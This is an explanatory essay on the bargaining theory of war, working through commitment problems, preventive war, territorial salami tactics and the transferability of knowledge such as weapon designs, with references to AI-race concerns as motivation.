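# Knowledge and territory as objects of bargaining that shift power

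## How shifting power can cause war between states that could bargain

States bargain over land, money, trade and weapons, and some of these affect which state will be stronger afterwards. A mountain pass is useful in peacetime, but it also gives the state that holds it a better chance of winning the next war. An object is power-shifting if the way states divide it today changes each side's chance of winning a future war. Theorists of international relations have studied these objects mainly through territory, which is probably what states have fought over most.

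Knowledge shifts power too. A government that learns how to enrich uranium may become far more dangerous to its neighbours without gaining territory. Unlike territory, knowledge can be shared without being given up, but a state that shares a design cannot take it back. An invading army cannot easily remove knowledge from the people who have learned it, and what they already know helps them to find out more. These properties may affect the risk of preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later.

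Artificial intelligence has made this subject more relevant to practical politics. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure rivals who might otherwise attack to stop it from acquiring very powerful AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) list fear of a shifting balance of power as one danger of a race between the United States and China. Both papers draw on a theory of war that political scientists developed with armies and territory in mind.

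### Why war is a puzzle

When a war ends, the two sides hold some division of whatever they fought over. Had they agreed on that division beforehand, both would have avoided the losses from fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that most familiar explanations of war don't account for their failure to agree. Even if no world government exists to stop a war, or one side expects to gain from it, we still need to explain why the two governments did not find a bargain that both preferred to war.

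Suppose two players have $100 to divide. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each player. Both are therefore better off with any split that gives each of them more than $30, such as $50 each or $60 and $40.

More generally, suppose the prize is worth 1, state A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two states c_A and c_B. War is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B, so both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. This interval, called the bargaining range, is as wide as the total cost of the war. A change in the balance of power moves the range up or down without closing it. A stronger state gets a larger share, but neither state gains by fighting.

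The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that states do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the prize. The last assumption seems doubtful for a prize such as a throne, but Fearon replied that states can usually add money or other concessions to balance a deal. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) went further, arguing that two claimants could draw lots for the throne at the same odds that a war would give them, instead of fighting. The obstacle is that the loser of the draw may refuse to accept the outcome.

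That leaves two explanations for war between rational governments. One is private information: a government knows more about its own army and resolve than its rival does, and it has reason to bluff, so each may misjudge what the other will accept. This surely explains a good deal, but it fits some wars badly. Powell points out that in the late 1930s Britain grew more willing to fight as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. If private information had been the only obstacle, learning more should have made a settlement easier.

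### The commitment problem

The other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will have reason to break it later. No court can enforce agreements between great powers the way courts enforce contracts within a country, so a great power can rely on another's promise only to the extent that the other will have an interest in keeping it.

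This matters most when power is shifting. The declining state is the side whose chance of winning a war is about to fall, and the rising state is the side whose chance is about to increase. The rising state wants to avoid a war while it is weak and would gladly promise to be generous later, but by then it will be strong enough to demand more. In Fearon's example, Russia before 1914 might have wished to promise Austria-Hungary that it would not push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia had a larger army. Fearon does not conclude that this caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and their fear of its growth made them more willing to risk war.

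A declining state fears the peace terms it will later have to accept, even if it does not expect an attack. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to take Saudi Arabia in 1990, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained leverage through its power over the oil market. Two governments can understand each other perfectly and still be unable to ensure that a deal will be kept.

A promise not to exploit a future advantage is harder to believe when the advantage is larger. A government can stake its reputation on such a promise, but Patell and Guest note that the gains from exploiting a decisive lead in AI could far exceed any ordinary penalty for breaking its word. They also see some hope in uncertainty, because a rival that doubts such a lead is possible needs less reassurance than one that is sure of it.

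### When the declining state fights

To find how large the shift must be to cause war, suppose the two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, forever. Both value a payoff next period at δ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1, so the whole stream of prizes is worth 1/(1−δ). In each period the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the prize forever, and the declining state loses c once from fighting. The declining state wins with probability p if it fights now and p' if it fights in any later period.

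If it fights now, it can expect

p/(1−δ) − c.

If it waits, the rising state will offer just enough next period to prevent a war then, and no more. Peace from that point on is therefore worth exactly what war would be worth at that point, p'/(1−δ) − c. In the meantime the rising state can be as generous as it likes with the current prize, but the current prize is only worth 1. The most that waiting can bring is

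1 + δ[p'/(1−δ) − c].

The declining state fights if the first amount exceeds the second. Multiplying through by 1−δ and collecting terms gives the condition for preventive war:

**p − δp' > (1−δ)(1 + (1−δ)c).**

Fearon wrote the condition in terms of the rising state's chances, so his version looks different, but it is the same inequality.

If δ = 0.9 and c = 1, the stream of prizes is worth 10 and a war costs the declining state a tenth of that. The right-hand side of the inequality is then 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11. A state with p = 0.6 fights if 0.6 − 0.9p' is more than 0.11, that is, if it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 0.544. A state with p = 0.5 fights if it expects its chance to fall below about 0.433. An expected drop of about six or seven percentage points is therefore enough in these cases.

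The state at 0.6 will fight if it expects to fall to 0.5, because war now is worth 6 − 1 = 5 and waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Yet both sides would prefer some deals to war. If the declining state kept 55 per cent of the prize in every period, it would get 5.5 and the rising state would get 4.5, whereas a war would give the rising state less than 4. The deal fails because both sides know that, from the next period on, the declining state would accept 40 per cent rather than fight.

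The cost of war, c, has surprisingly little effect here unless it is very large. Raising c from 1 to 4 increases the right-hand side only from 0.11 to 0.14. A state that fears war today will also fear it next period, when the rising state will take advantage of that fear, so c appears on both sides of the comparison and nearly cancels out. At c = 5, half the value of the entire stream, war is worth just 1 to the state with a 0.6 chance of winning, and the rising state can match that by handing over the current prize. The declining state then has no reason to fight, however far its chances are about to fall.

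### How large and how fast

Powell found the same problem outside preventive war, in models of coups, long civil wars and crises in which striking first brings an advantage. In such crises, a state that holds its fire lets its rival strike first, which itself shifts power. In all three cases, the side that is temporarily weak has to concede enough to keep the stronger side from fighting. If it can't concede that much at once, it has to spread the concessions over time, and it will stop making them when it no longer needs to. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts within a single period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting.

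The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. In the running example, a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 in one step puts the left-hand side at 0.15, and war follows. If the state instead spends one period at 0.55 on the way down, the left-hand side is 0.105 at the first step and 0.10 at the second. Both are below 0.11, so there is no war, although the state ends up just as weak. The slower shift requires the rising state to give up 95 per cent of the prize in the first period and 90 per cent in the second before it cuts its rival's share to 40 per cent for good.

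The figures also depend on who makes the offers. In the running example, the rising state makes them and so keeps everything saved by avoiding war. Powell's general condition is stricter, because it covers only shifts so large that no division of those savings could prevent war. If war also lowers the rising state's payoff by 1, his condition replaces 0.11 with 0.29, and the state at 0.6 must expect to fall below about 0.344 for the condition to hold. The thresholds of 0.544 and 0.433 are therefore at the end of the theory's range where war occurs most easily. They are useful for comparing one kind of object with another, but much less useful for estimating when real governments would fight.

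### Shifts that happen anyway and shifts that a concession causes

So far p has fallen by itself, as it does when a rival's economy or army grows faster. No agreement the declining state signs causes the fall, and its only choice is whether to fight before it happens. The rising state may be able to remedy this by handing over some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, since a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. The remedy works only if the sources of power can be divided and reliably transferred.

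A concession can also shift power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. The islands themselves were a small loss, but giving them up would have weakened Finland's position in later bargaining.

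The inequality still applies, with p' now standing for the declining state's chance of winning after the concession. But unlike a state whose rival is simply growing, this state can refuse the concession and keep its strength. War then requires a rival that would rather fight than go without the concession. The two sides can also choose how much to transfer at a time, and in a 1996 model of Fearon's, whether they fight depends almost entirely on whether they can make each transfer small enough.

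### Evidence from the laboratory

Historical records are a poor test of whether shifting power causes war, because real power shifts coincide with fear, ambition and bad information. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, designed laboratory experiments to separate the effects of the commitment problem from those of private information. The commitment problem sharply increased the incidence of conflict. Once power was shifting, private information made no significant difference. To check whether the mechanism operates outside the laboratory, Quek also studied Japan's decision-making on the eve of the Pacific War and found that the case agreed with the experiments.

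*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), a later experiment, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. In Nanjing, 230 participants played 20 rounds of a two-stage game with 10 tokens to divide in each stage. A rising player made the offers, and a declining player accepted or fought. A fight cost each player 5 tokens, and the winner took all 20. The declining player's chance of winning was 80 per cent in the first stage and 30 per cent in the second. Fighting in the first stage was therefore worth 11 tokens on average to the declining player, but the rising player could offer at most 10 in that stage. A rational declining player who cares only about average winnings should always fight in the first stage.

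In a second version, the declining player started at 70 per cent. Fighting was then worth 9 tokens, which the rising player could match immediately. A third version kept the 80 per cent but made the rising player's promise for the second stage binding. No one should fight in either version.

| Version of the game | Predicted first-stage fights | Observed first-stage fights |
|---|---|---|
| Large shift, promises not binding | 100% | 56.6% |
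| Smaller shift, promises not binding | 0% | 41.0% |
| Large shift, promises binding | 0% | 44.3% |

Both changes moved people in the predicted direction, but much less than predicted. Part of the gap may well arise because some declining players preferred a certain 10 tokens to a gamble worth 11 on average, and so did not fight. Another reason is that rising players who could make binding promises often promised too little. In 42.2 per cent of cases they promised less than the 11 tokens needed to make peace worthwhile. Declining players fought after 59.8 per cent of these low offers and 31.8 per cent of sufficient ones. Abbink and colleagues also found less fighting when players could exchange messages or met the same partner in every round. Fighting almost disappeared when it cost 9 tokens and the first offer was large.

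People also respond to things the model leaves out. In *War and Peace*, Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025) had pairs of players trade places in strength over 21 periods while the prize grew, shrank or stayed the same. Standard theory predicts the same amount of conflict in all three cases, but the players fought most when the prize was shrinking and least when it was growing. Students playing for tokens are very different from a cabinet deciding on war, but the experiments support treating the commitment problem as a real pressure towards conflict that people quite often resist.

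### From land to other objects

The object of bargaining, whether a hill or a reactor design, enters the inequality only through its effect on p and p'. But a state that cedes a hill no longer has it, while a state that shares a reactor design keeps the design and loses only its monopoly. Does this difference between land and knowledge affect the risk of preventive war?

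## Territory: the standard model of an object that shifts power

Theorists understand bargaining over land better than bargaining over any other object that shifts power, so land is a natural baseline. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states bargaining over land that also makes its holder stronger. In the model, one state usually takes the other's land in small pieces without a war. It is unusual for the threatened state to refuse the first demand and end up at war, as Finland did in 1939, or for both sides to hold firm so that the border never moves.

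### The game

States A and B together hold all the land. A's share is x and B's is 1 − x. In each period A proposes a new division, and B either accepts it or goes to war. Fearon suggests picturing the demand as a grab in which A moves the border and B has to decide whether to fight to move it back. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, cite Russia's annexation of Crimea and China's island-building in the South China Sea as recent examples.

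War works as it did in the preventive-war calculation, except that A's chance of winning, p(x), now depends on how much land A held in the previous period. This chance is 0 if A held no land and 1 if A held all of it, and it never falls as A's share grows. The delay reflects the time a state needs to turn new land into soldiers, factories or fortifications. If A seizes land, B can therefore fight straight away, before the land adds to A's strength, or accept the loss and face a stronger A in the next period.

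Suppose A held x₀ last period and now demands x₁. By fighting, B can expect (1 − p(x₀))/(1−δ) − c, where c is B's cost of war. By accepting, it enjoys 1 − x₁ for one period. After that, as in the earlier calculation, A leaves it only what a war would then be worth to it. A's best demand therefore makes B indifferent between fighting and accepting:

**(1 − p(x₀))/(1−δ) − c = 1 − x₁ + δ[(1 − p(x₁))/(1−δ) − c].**

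Last period's border fixes the left-hand side, so A can solve the equation for x₁. Substituting x₁ for x₀ then gives the next demand, and repeating this step gives the whole path of the border.

### Why nobody fights

B would certainly accept an offer of all the land. As A demands more, B's payoff from accepting falls, both because B keeps less land this period and because it will be weaker in the next. If A can divide the land as finely as it likes, and p(x) is continuous, so that a tiny change in land causes at most a tiny change in the chance of winning, then B's payoff falls without jumps. Unless B is so weak that it would accept losing everything, its payoff at some point equals what it expects from a war, and that point marks the largest demand B will accept. If B's strength far exceeds its share of the land, the point lies below A's current holding, and A has to hand over some land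 to avoid war.

A also prefers making this demand to fighting, because the side that makes the offers again keeps everything saved by avoiding war.

B can see all the later demands coming, so why does it not stop A at the first one? The simplest case, p(x) = x, gives the answer. A state with 40 per cent of the land then has a 40 per cent chance of winning. A slice of size s costs B that much land now, and it also lowers what B can hold out for in every later period. The total loss is s/(1−δ). On the other hand, accepting lets B put off the cost of a war by one period, which is worth (1−δ)c. A takes the slice that makes these two amounts equal:

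**s = c(1−δ)².**

With δ = 0.9 and c = 1, each slice is 0.01 of the land. Suppose A starts with 40 per cent of the land and B with 60. A war is worth 6 − 1 = 5 to B. If A moves the border to 41 per cent, B gets 0.59 now and 0.9 × 4.9 = 4.41 from later periods, which also adds up to 5, so B accepts. If A tried to take 45 per cent, accepting would be worth only 4.6 to B, and B would fight.

If land were valuable but made no difference to military strength, A's chance of winning would stay at 40 per cent. A could immediately demand enough land to hold half, a gain of c(1−δ), or 0.1, because keeping the other half forever is worth 5 to B, the same as war. A could never take more. When land brings power, A needs ten periods to gain as much, or 1/(1−δ) periods in general. B's fear of later demands therefore makes it resist more, but this only slows A down. After the ten periods A is stronger than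 when it started, and it keeps taking land until B has none. With these numbers, war is worth nothing to B once it holds only a tenth of the land, so B does better to give up the rest than to fight.

More patient states move more slowly. If war always costs B a tenth of the value of holding all the land forever, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 shrinks the slice from 0.01 to 0.001.

This is commonly called salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of expansion through limited, repeatable grabs, argues that they appeal most to leaders when retaliation would be costly, which is consistent with the role of c in the formula. Gradual transfers can also suit the threatened side. In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, Sonin (2008) found that when neither side can make binding commitments, a continuous stream of transfers appeases an aggressor better than a lump sum.

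### How much strength each piece of land brings

B's slow disappearance depends on assuming that power rises one-for-one with land. Fearon also tried linear functions with other slopes, p(x) = ½(1−b) + bx, limited to values between 0 and 1. An equal split of the land always gives equal chances of winning, and each additional percentage point of land raises A's chance by b percentage points. The outcomes below again use δ = 0.9 and c = 1.

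| Slope b | A starts with 30% of the land | A starts with 50% of the land |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 33.6% next period, 70% in the end | 51.8% next period, 70% in the end |
| 1 | 31% next period, everything in the end | 51% next period, everything in the end |
| 2 | 29.5% next period, 10% in the end | 50.5% next period, everything in the end |

When the slope is gentle, both starting points lead to the same border. As B gives up land, its strength falls more slowly than its holding, so war becomes increasingly attractive compared with keeping what it has left. The process stops at 70 per cent, where B's remaining land is worth 3 to it if it can keep it forever. B still has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war, so war is also worth 4 − 1 = 3, and B will give up no more land.

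A steep slope reverses this. A state that concedes land loses more power than land, so the next demand is harder to resist. The outcome now depends on the starting point. In this example, if A starts a little above 40 per cent, it ends up with everything, but if it starts a little below, it has to keep appeasing B until it holds only a tenth of the land, which is too little for B to fight over.

Scholars of international relations call the gentle slope defence dominance and the steep one offence dominance, although they also use these terms for several other things. In the model, the steep slope leads to the elimination of small states, because no state can credibly threaten war over a small enough slice of territory. The border does not freeze, even though each side has so much to lose from the first concession.

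Some of this depends on the assumption that A makes all the demands. When the slope is exactly 1, whichever state makes the demands absorbs the other. Fearon showed that the other two patterns hold under any bargaining procedure in which either side can fight instead of accepting, as long as the border only moves in one direction and each state would rather fight than accept certain divisions forever.

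### When war returns

In the model, peace requires three conditions. One is that leaders do not enjoy gambling. A government that prefers a 50% chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half may fight no matter what its rival offers. Fearon did not think this explains many wars, because most leaders care a great deal about keeping their regime and territory intact.

Land may also be hard to divide. A government might, for nationalist reasons, see no value in half a province, or two states might be unable to share a small island. Suppose the slope is a gentle ½ and A holds a fifth of the land. Its chance of winning is 35 per cent, so if war also reduces A's payoff by 1, fighting is worth 2.5 to it. Its current land is worth only 2, so A will not accept the current border. If land is divisible, A can take about another 4.5 per cent and B will let it. If land changes hands only in blocks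 of a tenth, giving up one block would leave B with a payoff of 5.2, while fighting is worth 5.5, so B refuses and A goes to war.

Smaller blocks would prevent this particular war, but for any block size, sufficiently patient states would fight over a single block because the consequences of losing it last forever. Fearon found that with blocks of any size and very patient states, a rough balance of power keeps the border fixed, a moderate imbalance causes war, and an extreme imbalance leads to peace. Under defence dominance, the smaller states make the demands, as A does here.

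The remaining danger is a jump in p(x). Fearon's example is a river halfway between two capitals. A state that holds its own bank can defend itself well, but if it loses any ground there, its rival can cross in force and conquer the rest. So A is certain to lose a war if it holds less than half the land and certain to win if it holds more. If the border is exactly on the river, the outcome depends on how good the two armies are.

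Suppose A has the better army and a 70 per cent chance of winning a war fought from the river, and that war reduces each side's payoff by 1. With δ = 0.9, war is worth 6 to A and a permanent border on the river is worth only 5, so A is dissatisfied. War is worth 2 to B. But if B gives up even a strip of its own bank, it will have at most half the land for one more period and then lose everything, which is worth no more than 0.5. So B fights. Both sides would have preferred a permanent border that gave A 65 per cent of the land, worth 6.5 to A and 3.5 to B. But A cannot credibly promise to stop there, because once it is across the river it can take whatever it wants.

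The result depends on A's chance of winning a war fought from the river. Below 60 per cent, a war is worth less to A than the existing border, so A leaves the river alone. Above 85 per cent, a war is worth so little to B that B gives way without one. War occurs between those figures. This supports the old belief among diplomats that imbalances of power are dangerous. It also answers the long-standing objection that a weak state could simply offer more, since the state cannot do that safely if the smallest offer would destroy its ability to defend itself.

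Fearon suggested that such jumps in the chance of winning a war might occur at mountains, lines of fixed fortifications and positions such as the Golan Heights. He also reported the political scientist Harrison Wagner's suggestion that leaders may not think in smooth probabilities. A cabinet may believe that it has a chance with its present border but none if it concedes another mile, and it will then act as if the jump were real.

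In Fearon's version, even a very small jump in power can cause war if the states are patient enough. Powell showed that this result can depend on treating the cost of war as one-off, because such a cost becomes trivial next to the value of the land when states care enough about the distant future. If war permanently destroys a fraction d of the land's value, the size of the jump needed for war depends on who makes the offers. Any jump can still be enough when the state demanding land makes them. When the threatened state makes them, it keeps the savings from peace, which help offset its loss of power, and for very patient states the jump then has to be at least d/(1−d). If war destroys a fifth of the value, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points, and few ridges or rivers are likely to shift power that much.

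Baliga and Sjöström (2013), in *Bargaining and War*, a survey of formal models, objected instead that a theorist can explain almost anything by assuming a jump wherever a war broke out and a smooth curve wherever peace held. The theory needs an independent account of where jumps come from.

### Bargaining over power itself

Fearon (1995) mentioned that a rising state might prevent a war by giving up some of its future strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, worked out when this succeeds.

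In Chadefaux's model, two states bargain for two periods over a territory and, separately, over a stock of military resources. The territory is valuable to own but adds nothing to power. The resources determine each state's chance of winning a war and have no other use. He proves that war never occurs in this game (Proposition 2), using an offer that is always available. Suppose A has a 40 per cent chance of winning. It can propose that both armies stay as they are and that it take 40 per cent of the territory this period. B then gets the share it could expect from fighting and will be just as strong next period, so it has no reason to fight now. A also does better than it would by fighting.

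The result covers shifts of any size, but only because the two sides can negotiate over every source of power, so none grows outside the agreement. Chadefaux gives the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example. The United States had announced that it would build a navy second to none, Britain had the largest fleet and was about to lose its lead, and the treaty limited both of them along with Japan, France and Italy. Meeting the limits meant destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. He also cites the partition of Poland in 1772. Russian victories over Turkey had alarmed Austria, and Russia restored the balance by letting Austria take Polish land as well.

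Chadefaux suspects that many more bargains of this kind leave no trace, because governments hold back from conquests and arms programmes that would frighten their neighbours. This is plausible but hard to test, because when nobody comes close to fighting a war, there is little evidence of what prevented it.

The optimistic result weakens when the object that states enjoy also makes them strong, as land usually does. Chadefaux therefore returned to Fearon's assumption that power depends on territory, but let the two states value the future differently. Under Proposition 3, war can then occur again even if p(x) is continuous, when it is steep enough that no division in the first period satisfies both sides.

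Suppose that A needs most of the land to defend itself. Its chance of winning a war is 0 if it holds less than 75 per cent and 1 if it holds more than 85, and rises in a straight line in between. A starts with 80 per cent, so each side has an even chance of winning. War costs each side 0.05. B holds only 20 per cent of the land but has an even chance of winning all of it, so it wants a good deal more.

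If both states care about the second period as much as the first, they can settle. A keeps 77 per cent of the land for now, which leaves it with a 20 per cent chance of winning next period, when B will collect 75 per cent. B is willing to wait, and A enjoys most of the land in the meantime. If neither state cares about the second period, they can split the land roughly in half today. But if A cares about the second period and B does not, B insists on at least 45 per cent immediately. Giving up that much would leave A defenceless, and it would get only 0.6 over the two periods, against 0.95 from a war, so A prefers to fight.

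So the dangerous pairing is a patient declining state with an impatient rising one. Chadefaux speculates that autocrats may be more patient than elected leaders, which would make a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy the worst case, but he admits that it is hard to observe how much a government values the future.

He found other obstacles too. A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour becomes weaker against all the others, and in a version of the model with three states this can make fighting the better choice. Voters and officers may resent the concession, as in Japan, where someone tried to assassinate the prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he signed a further naval agreement in 1930. And some sources of strength, such as morale or knowledge, are difficult to hand over.

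### What the model assumes about land

Fearon's results depend on three assumptions about the object: one side's gain is the other's loss, the winner takes the whole object, and holding a given share of it always yields the same power.

The first of these suits land very well, because the two shares always add up to 1 and a field on A's side of the border is not on B's. Less obviously, the model also assumes that A wants every field it can get. Schultz and Goemans (2019), in *Aims, claims, and the bargaining model of war*, point out that real states usually claim a limited and well-defined piece of a neighbour's territory, because more land would bring them little benefit or because its inhabitants would be hard to absorb and control. Using maps of territorial disputes from 1947 to 2000, they found that the size of a claim was only weakly related to the two sides' relative power and did not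 change even when power shifted dramatically. They also found that smaller claims were more likely to win some concession.

This fits poorly with salami tactics. If A's demands grew with its strength, claims should have expanded as challengers became more powerful. When a state wants only one valley, its neighbour can cede it without starting a series of concessions that ends in the neighbour's extinction. But the neighbour has to know that its rival wants nothing more, and governments have misjudged this before.

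The assumption about victory fits real land less well. In the model, the winner takes over the loser's territory intact and enjoys it forever. But armies devastate the land they fight over, and Powell's version with permanent destruction shows that this can change the predictions. People who live on conquered land may also resist for years, leaving the winner with little benefit from it. Both problems reduce what a war is worth, which should make states more willing to settle. Fearon also considered wars that end with a new border instead of the loser's elimination, and reported very similar results. His conclusions therefore do not seem to depend on total conquest, though they do depend on force being able to transfer land.

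The assumption that a holding yields fixed power is the roughest of the three. Chadefaux remarks that Brazil has far more territory than Great Britain, and that territory alone does not determine power. Owners also build roads, dig mines and fortify hills, so the same province may be worth much more to an army after twenty years. In the model, the function p(x) never changes, so A can become stronger only by taking land from B.

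In Baliga and Sjöström's model of territorial grabs, a state that builds settlements on its land gives its rival more reason to try a grab, even though building them might seem to signal determination. The settlements raise the land's value, and a war could cost the state all of its land, so the state becomes more willing to give up a part to protect the rest.

Gaining land can also change how much a state wants to fight. Baliga and Sjöström's earlier survey cites work by Beviá and Corchón on transfers that make the recipient less aggressive, because it has more to lose in a war and less to win. Giving up land has the opposite effect. Because the land stays where it is, the state that gave it up may try to recapture it later if its army is strong enough. A government deciding whether to seize land therefore has to consider that doing so will make its neighbour more aggressive.

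## What counts as knowledge, and what only embodies it

Chadefaux listed knowledge among the sources of strength that are difficult to hand over. But people use the words "knowledge" and "technology" for several different things, and some, such as drawings, are much easier to hand over than others.

### Rivalry and excludability

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. A field is both rival and excludable. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) built a theory of economic growth around goods that are non-rival but at least partly excludable. His main example is the design for a new product. Any number of factories can use the design at the same time, but its owner may still be able to keep it from competitors.

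Whether a good is rival depends only on what kind of thing it is, but whether it is excludable also depends on the law and the cost of guarding it. A space in a shopping centre car park is rival, but keeping strangers out of it would cost more than it is worth. A company can protect a computer program with encryption or a copyright lawsuit. A government has to rely mostly on secrecy, because no court would stop another state from building a weapon.

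Romer used the manufacture of disk drives to show why non-rivalry matters. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on a design, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to make 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000 drives, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can use the same design. If F(A, X) is the output from non-rival inputs A and rival inputs X, then multiplying the rival inputs by λ is enough to multiply output by λ:

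**F(A, λX) = λF(A, X).**

If the firm also puts more work into the design, output grows by more than a factor of λ. In Romer's example, doubling the engineering hours raises the capacity of each drive from 20 megabytes to 30, so a firm that doubles every input produces three times as much storage.

A design is therefore worth more to a state with more factories, and can shift power more when that state acquires it. Suppose a new guidance system makes every missile 10 per cent more effective. A state with 1,000 missiles gains as much as if it had built another 100, while a state with 50 gains the equivalent of five.

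### Why ideas are hard to sell

A government can inspect a province before agreeing to a deal, but it can't inspect an idea in the same way. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that a buyer doesn't know what information is worth until it has the information, and by then it no longer needs to pay. Suppose one state offers another a better way to enrich uranium in exchange for a border province. If the seller explains the method first, the buyer can keep both the method and the province. If the seller demands the province first, the buyer may give it up for a method that is useless or that it already knows.

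Patents partly solve this problem within a country, because an inventor can reveal an idea and still charge for its use. Without that protection, Arrow expected buyers to rely on rough guides, such as what similar information had been worth in the past. They will pay too much for some ideas and turn down others they should have bought. Even specialists can find a method's value hard to judge. Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, recalls that few people in the nuclear industry took much notice when General Electric acquired the rights to a laser enrichment process in 2006, because decades of research had made lasers look like another commercial dead end.

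Arrow described other ways information leaks. A buyer can reproduce it cheaply and so destroy the seller's monopoly. Using information productively reveals at least part of it, and employees take what they know to their next job. He concluded that no amount of legal protection could give owners full control over who uses their information.

States have some ways around the disclosure problem. A government can show that a weapon works without showing how, such as by testing it in front of foreign observers. It can also teach a skill in stages and stop if the other side stops paying. Teaching in stages only works for knowledge that the buyer can't get all at once from a document, so knowledge may be easier to sell when it is harder to transfer.

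### Designs, skills, people and machines

"Technology" can mean a written design, such as a blueprint, formula or computer program. It can also mean tacit knowledge, which is skill people learn by practice and documents do not fully convey. An engineer with thirty years in manufacturing may see at once that one part will be easier to make than another but be unable to say exactly why.

Trained people carry tacit knowledge, but bargaining over a person differs from bargaining over a skill. A teacher still has the skill after the lesson but can be in only one place at a time, so a state that sends its best engineers abroad loses their work at home. Teaching is also slow. Romer remarked that it costs as much to teach a second person addition as to teach the first, whereas a second copy of a design costs almost nothing. Unlike a design, which can outlive everyone who worked on it, a skill disappears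 when the people who have it die.

Finally, "knowledge" can refer to objects that embody it, such as an engine or a missile. These are useful even to an owner who does not understand them.

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope that bombs and most reactors need, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms collect near the wall. A state could help another with enrichment by sending uranium, a centrifuge, a drawing of a centrifuge or an engineer who knows how to build one.

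| What the giver sends | Does the giver still have it? | Can the giver recall it, or an army retake it? | Does it help the recipient to learn more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | No | Yes, until the recipient uses it up | Hardly |
| A centrifuge | No | Yes, but the recipient keeps whatever it learned from the machine | Yes, if its engineers can work out how the machine was made |
| A drawing | Yes | No, once the recipient has copied it | Yes, if its engineers can follow the drawing |
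| An engineer | Not while the engineer is abroad | The engineer can go home, but the pupils keep their training | Yes, probably more than anything else here |

Uranium is much like land, though easier to ship. The drawing fits the description of knowledge best, because the giver still has it after sharing it, cannot take it back, and may have given the recipient a start on further research. The centrifuge and the engineer combine features of both. A centrifuge is a rival good, but the recipient can learn from it by measuring it and taking it apart from the day it arrives. An engineer can't work in two places at once, but both sides can use what the engineer teaches.

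Real transfers usually combine several of these, so their effects can't be undone all at once. If a supplier sends machines, manuals and instructors and then changes its mind, it may get back the machines and instructors. But what people in the recipient's country have learned, which is the hardest part to see, stays there.

### How easily knowledge moves

A recipient's absorptive capacity, meaning how much of a transferred technology it can use, depends on its laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying an advanced weapon now takes far more absorptive capacity than it did a century ago. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each new component can interfere with others. The margin for error has also shrunk, and three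 slightly loose screws can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

They also argue that the knowledge needed to build weapons has become more tacit and that large organisations now hold it collectively. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, an early American stealth aircraft. More than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so an engineer who defected could take only a small part of the knowledge it required. Even an organisation that has built a weapon can lose the skill if it stops.

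In one Cold War example, the Soviet Union, with help from the John Walker spy ring, found out how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers. It had the knowledge but lacked an object it needed to use it, because the manufacturing process required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any the Soviet Union could make.

Most of the article compares two rising powers that tried to copy a leading rival's best weapon. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with the firepower of two or three older ones. Germany had been seriously building warships for only a little more than a decade, and the head of its navy, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed research on the turbines such a ship needed. Germany still matched the *Dreadnought* within three to five years. When the two fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent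 of German shells hit their targets, which suggests that their technology was about equally good.

China had far more help in copying the American F-22 stealth fighter. According to Gilli and Gilli, its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters. It also recruited former employees of Western aerospace companies and obtained the wreck of an F-117 that came down in Serbia in 1999. China's stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017 with older, underpowered engines and a shape that was easier to detect from the side and rear. China spent about $22 billion on combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015 but was still struggling to build a good one in 2019.

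These cases show that a state can steal a design and still be unable to build the weapon. They are weaker evidence of how much the stolen designs were worth. The F-22 and the J-20 each took about twenty years to enter service, although China had started from Soviet aircraft of the 1950s and 1960s. China may well have gained a lot from imitation if it started that far behind and took no longer than the United States. Gilli and Gilli also cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20 and about $143 million for each F-22. They call this a saving of 14 to 20 per cent, but the figures imply 16 to 30 per cent. The price of one aircraft is weak evidence of savings on research, and lower wages may account for part of the difference.

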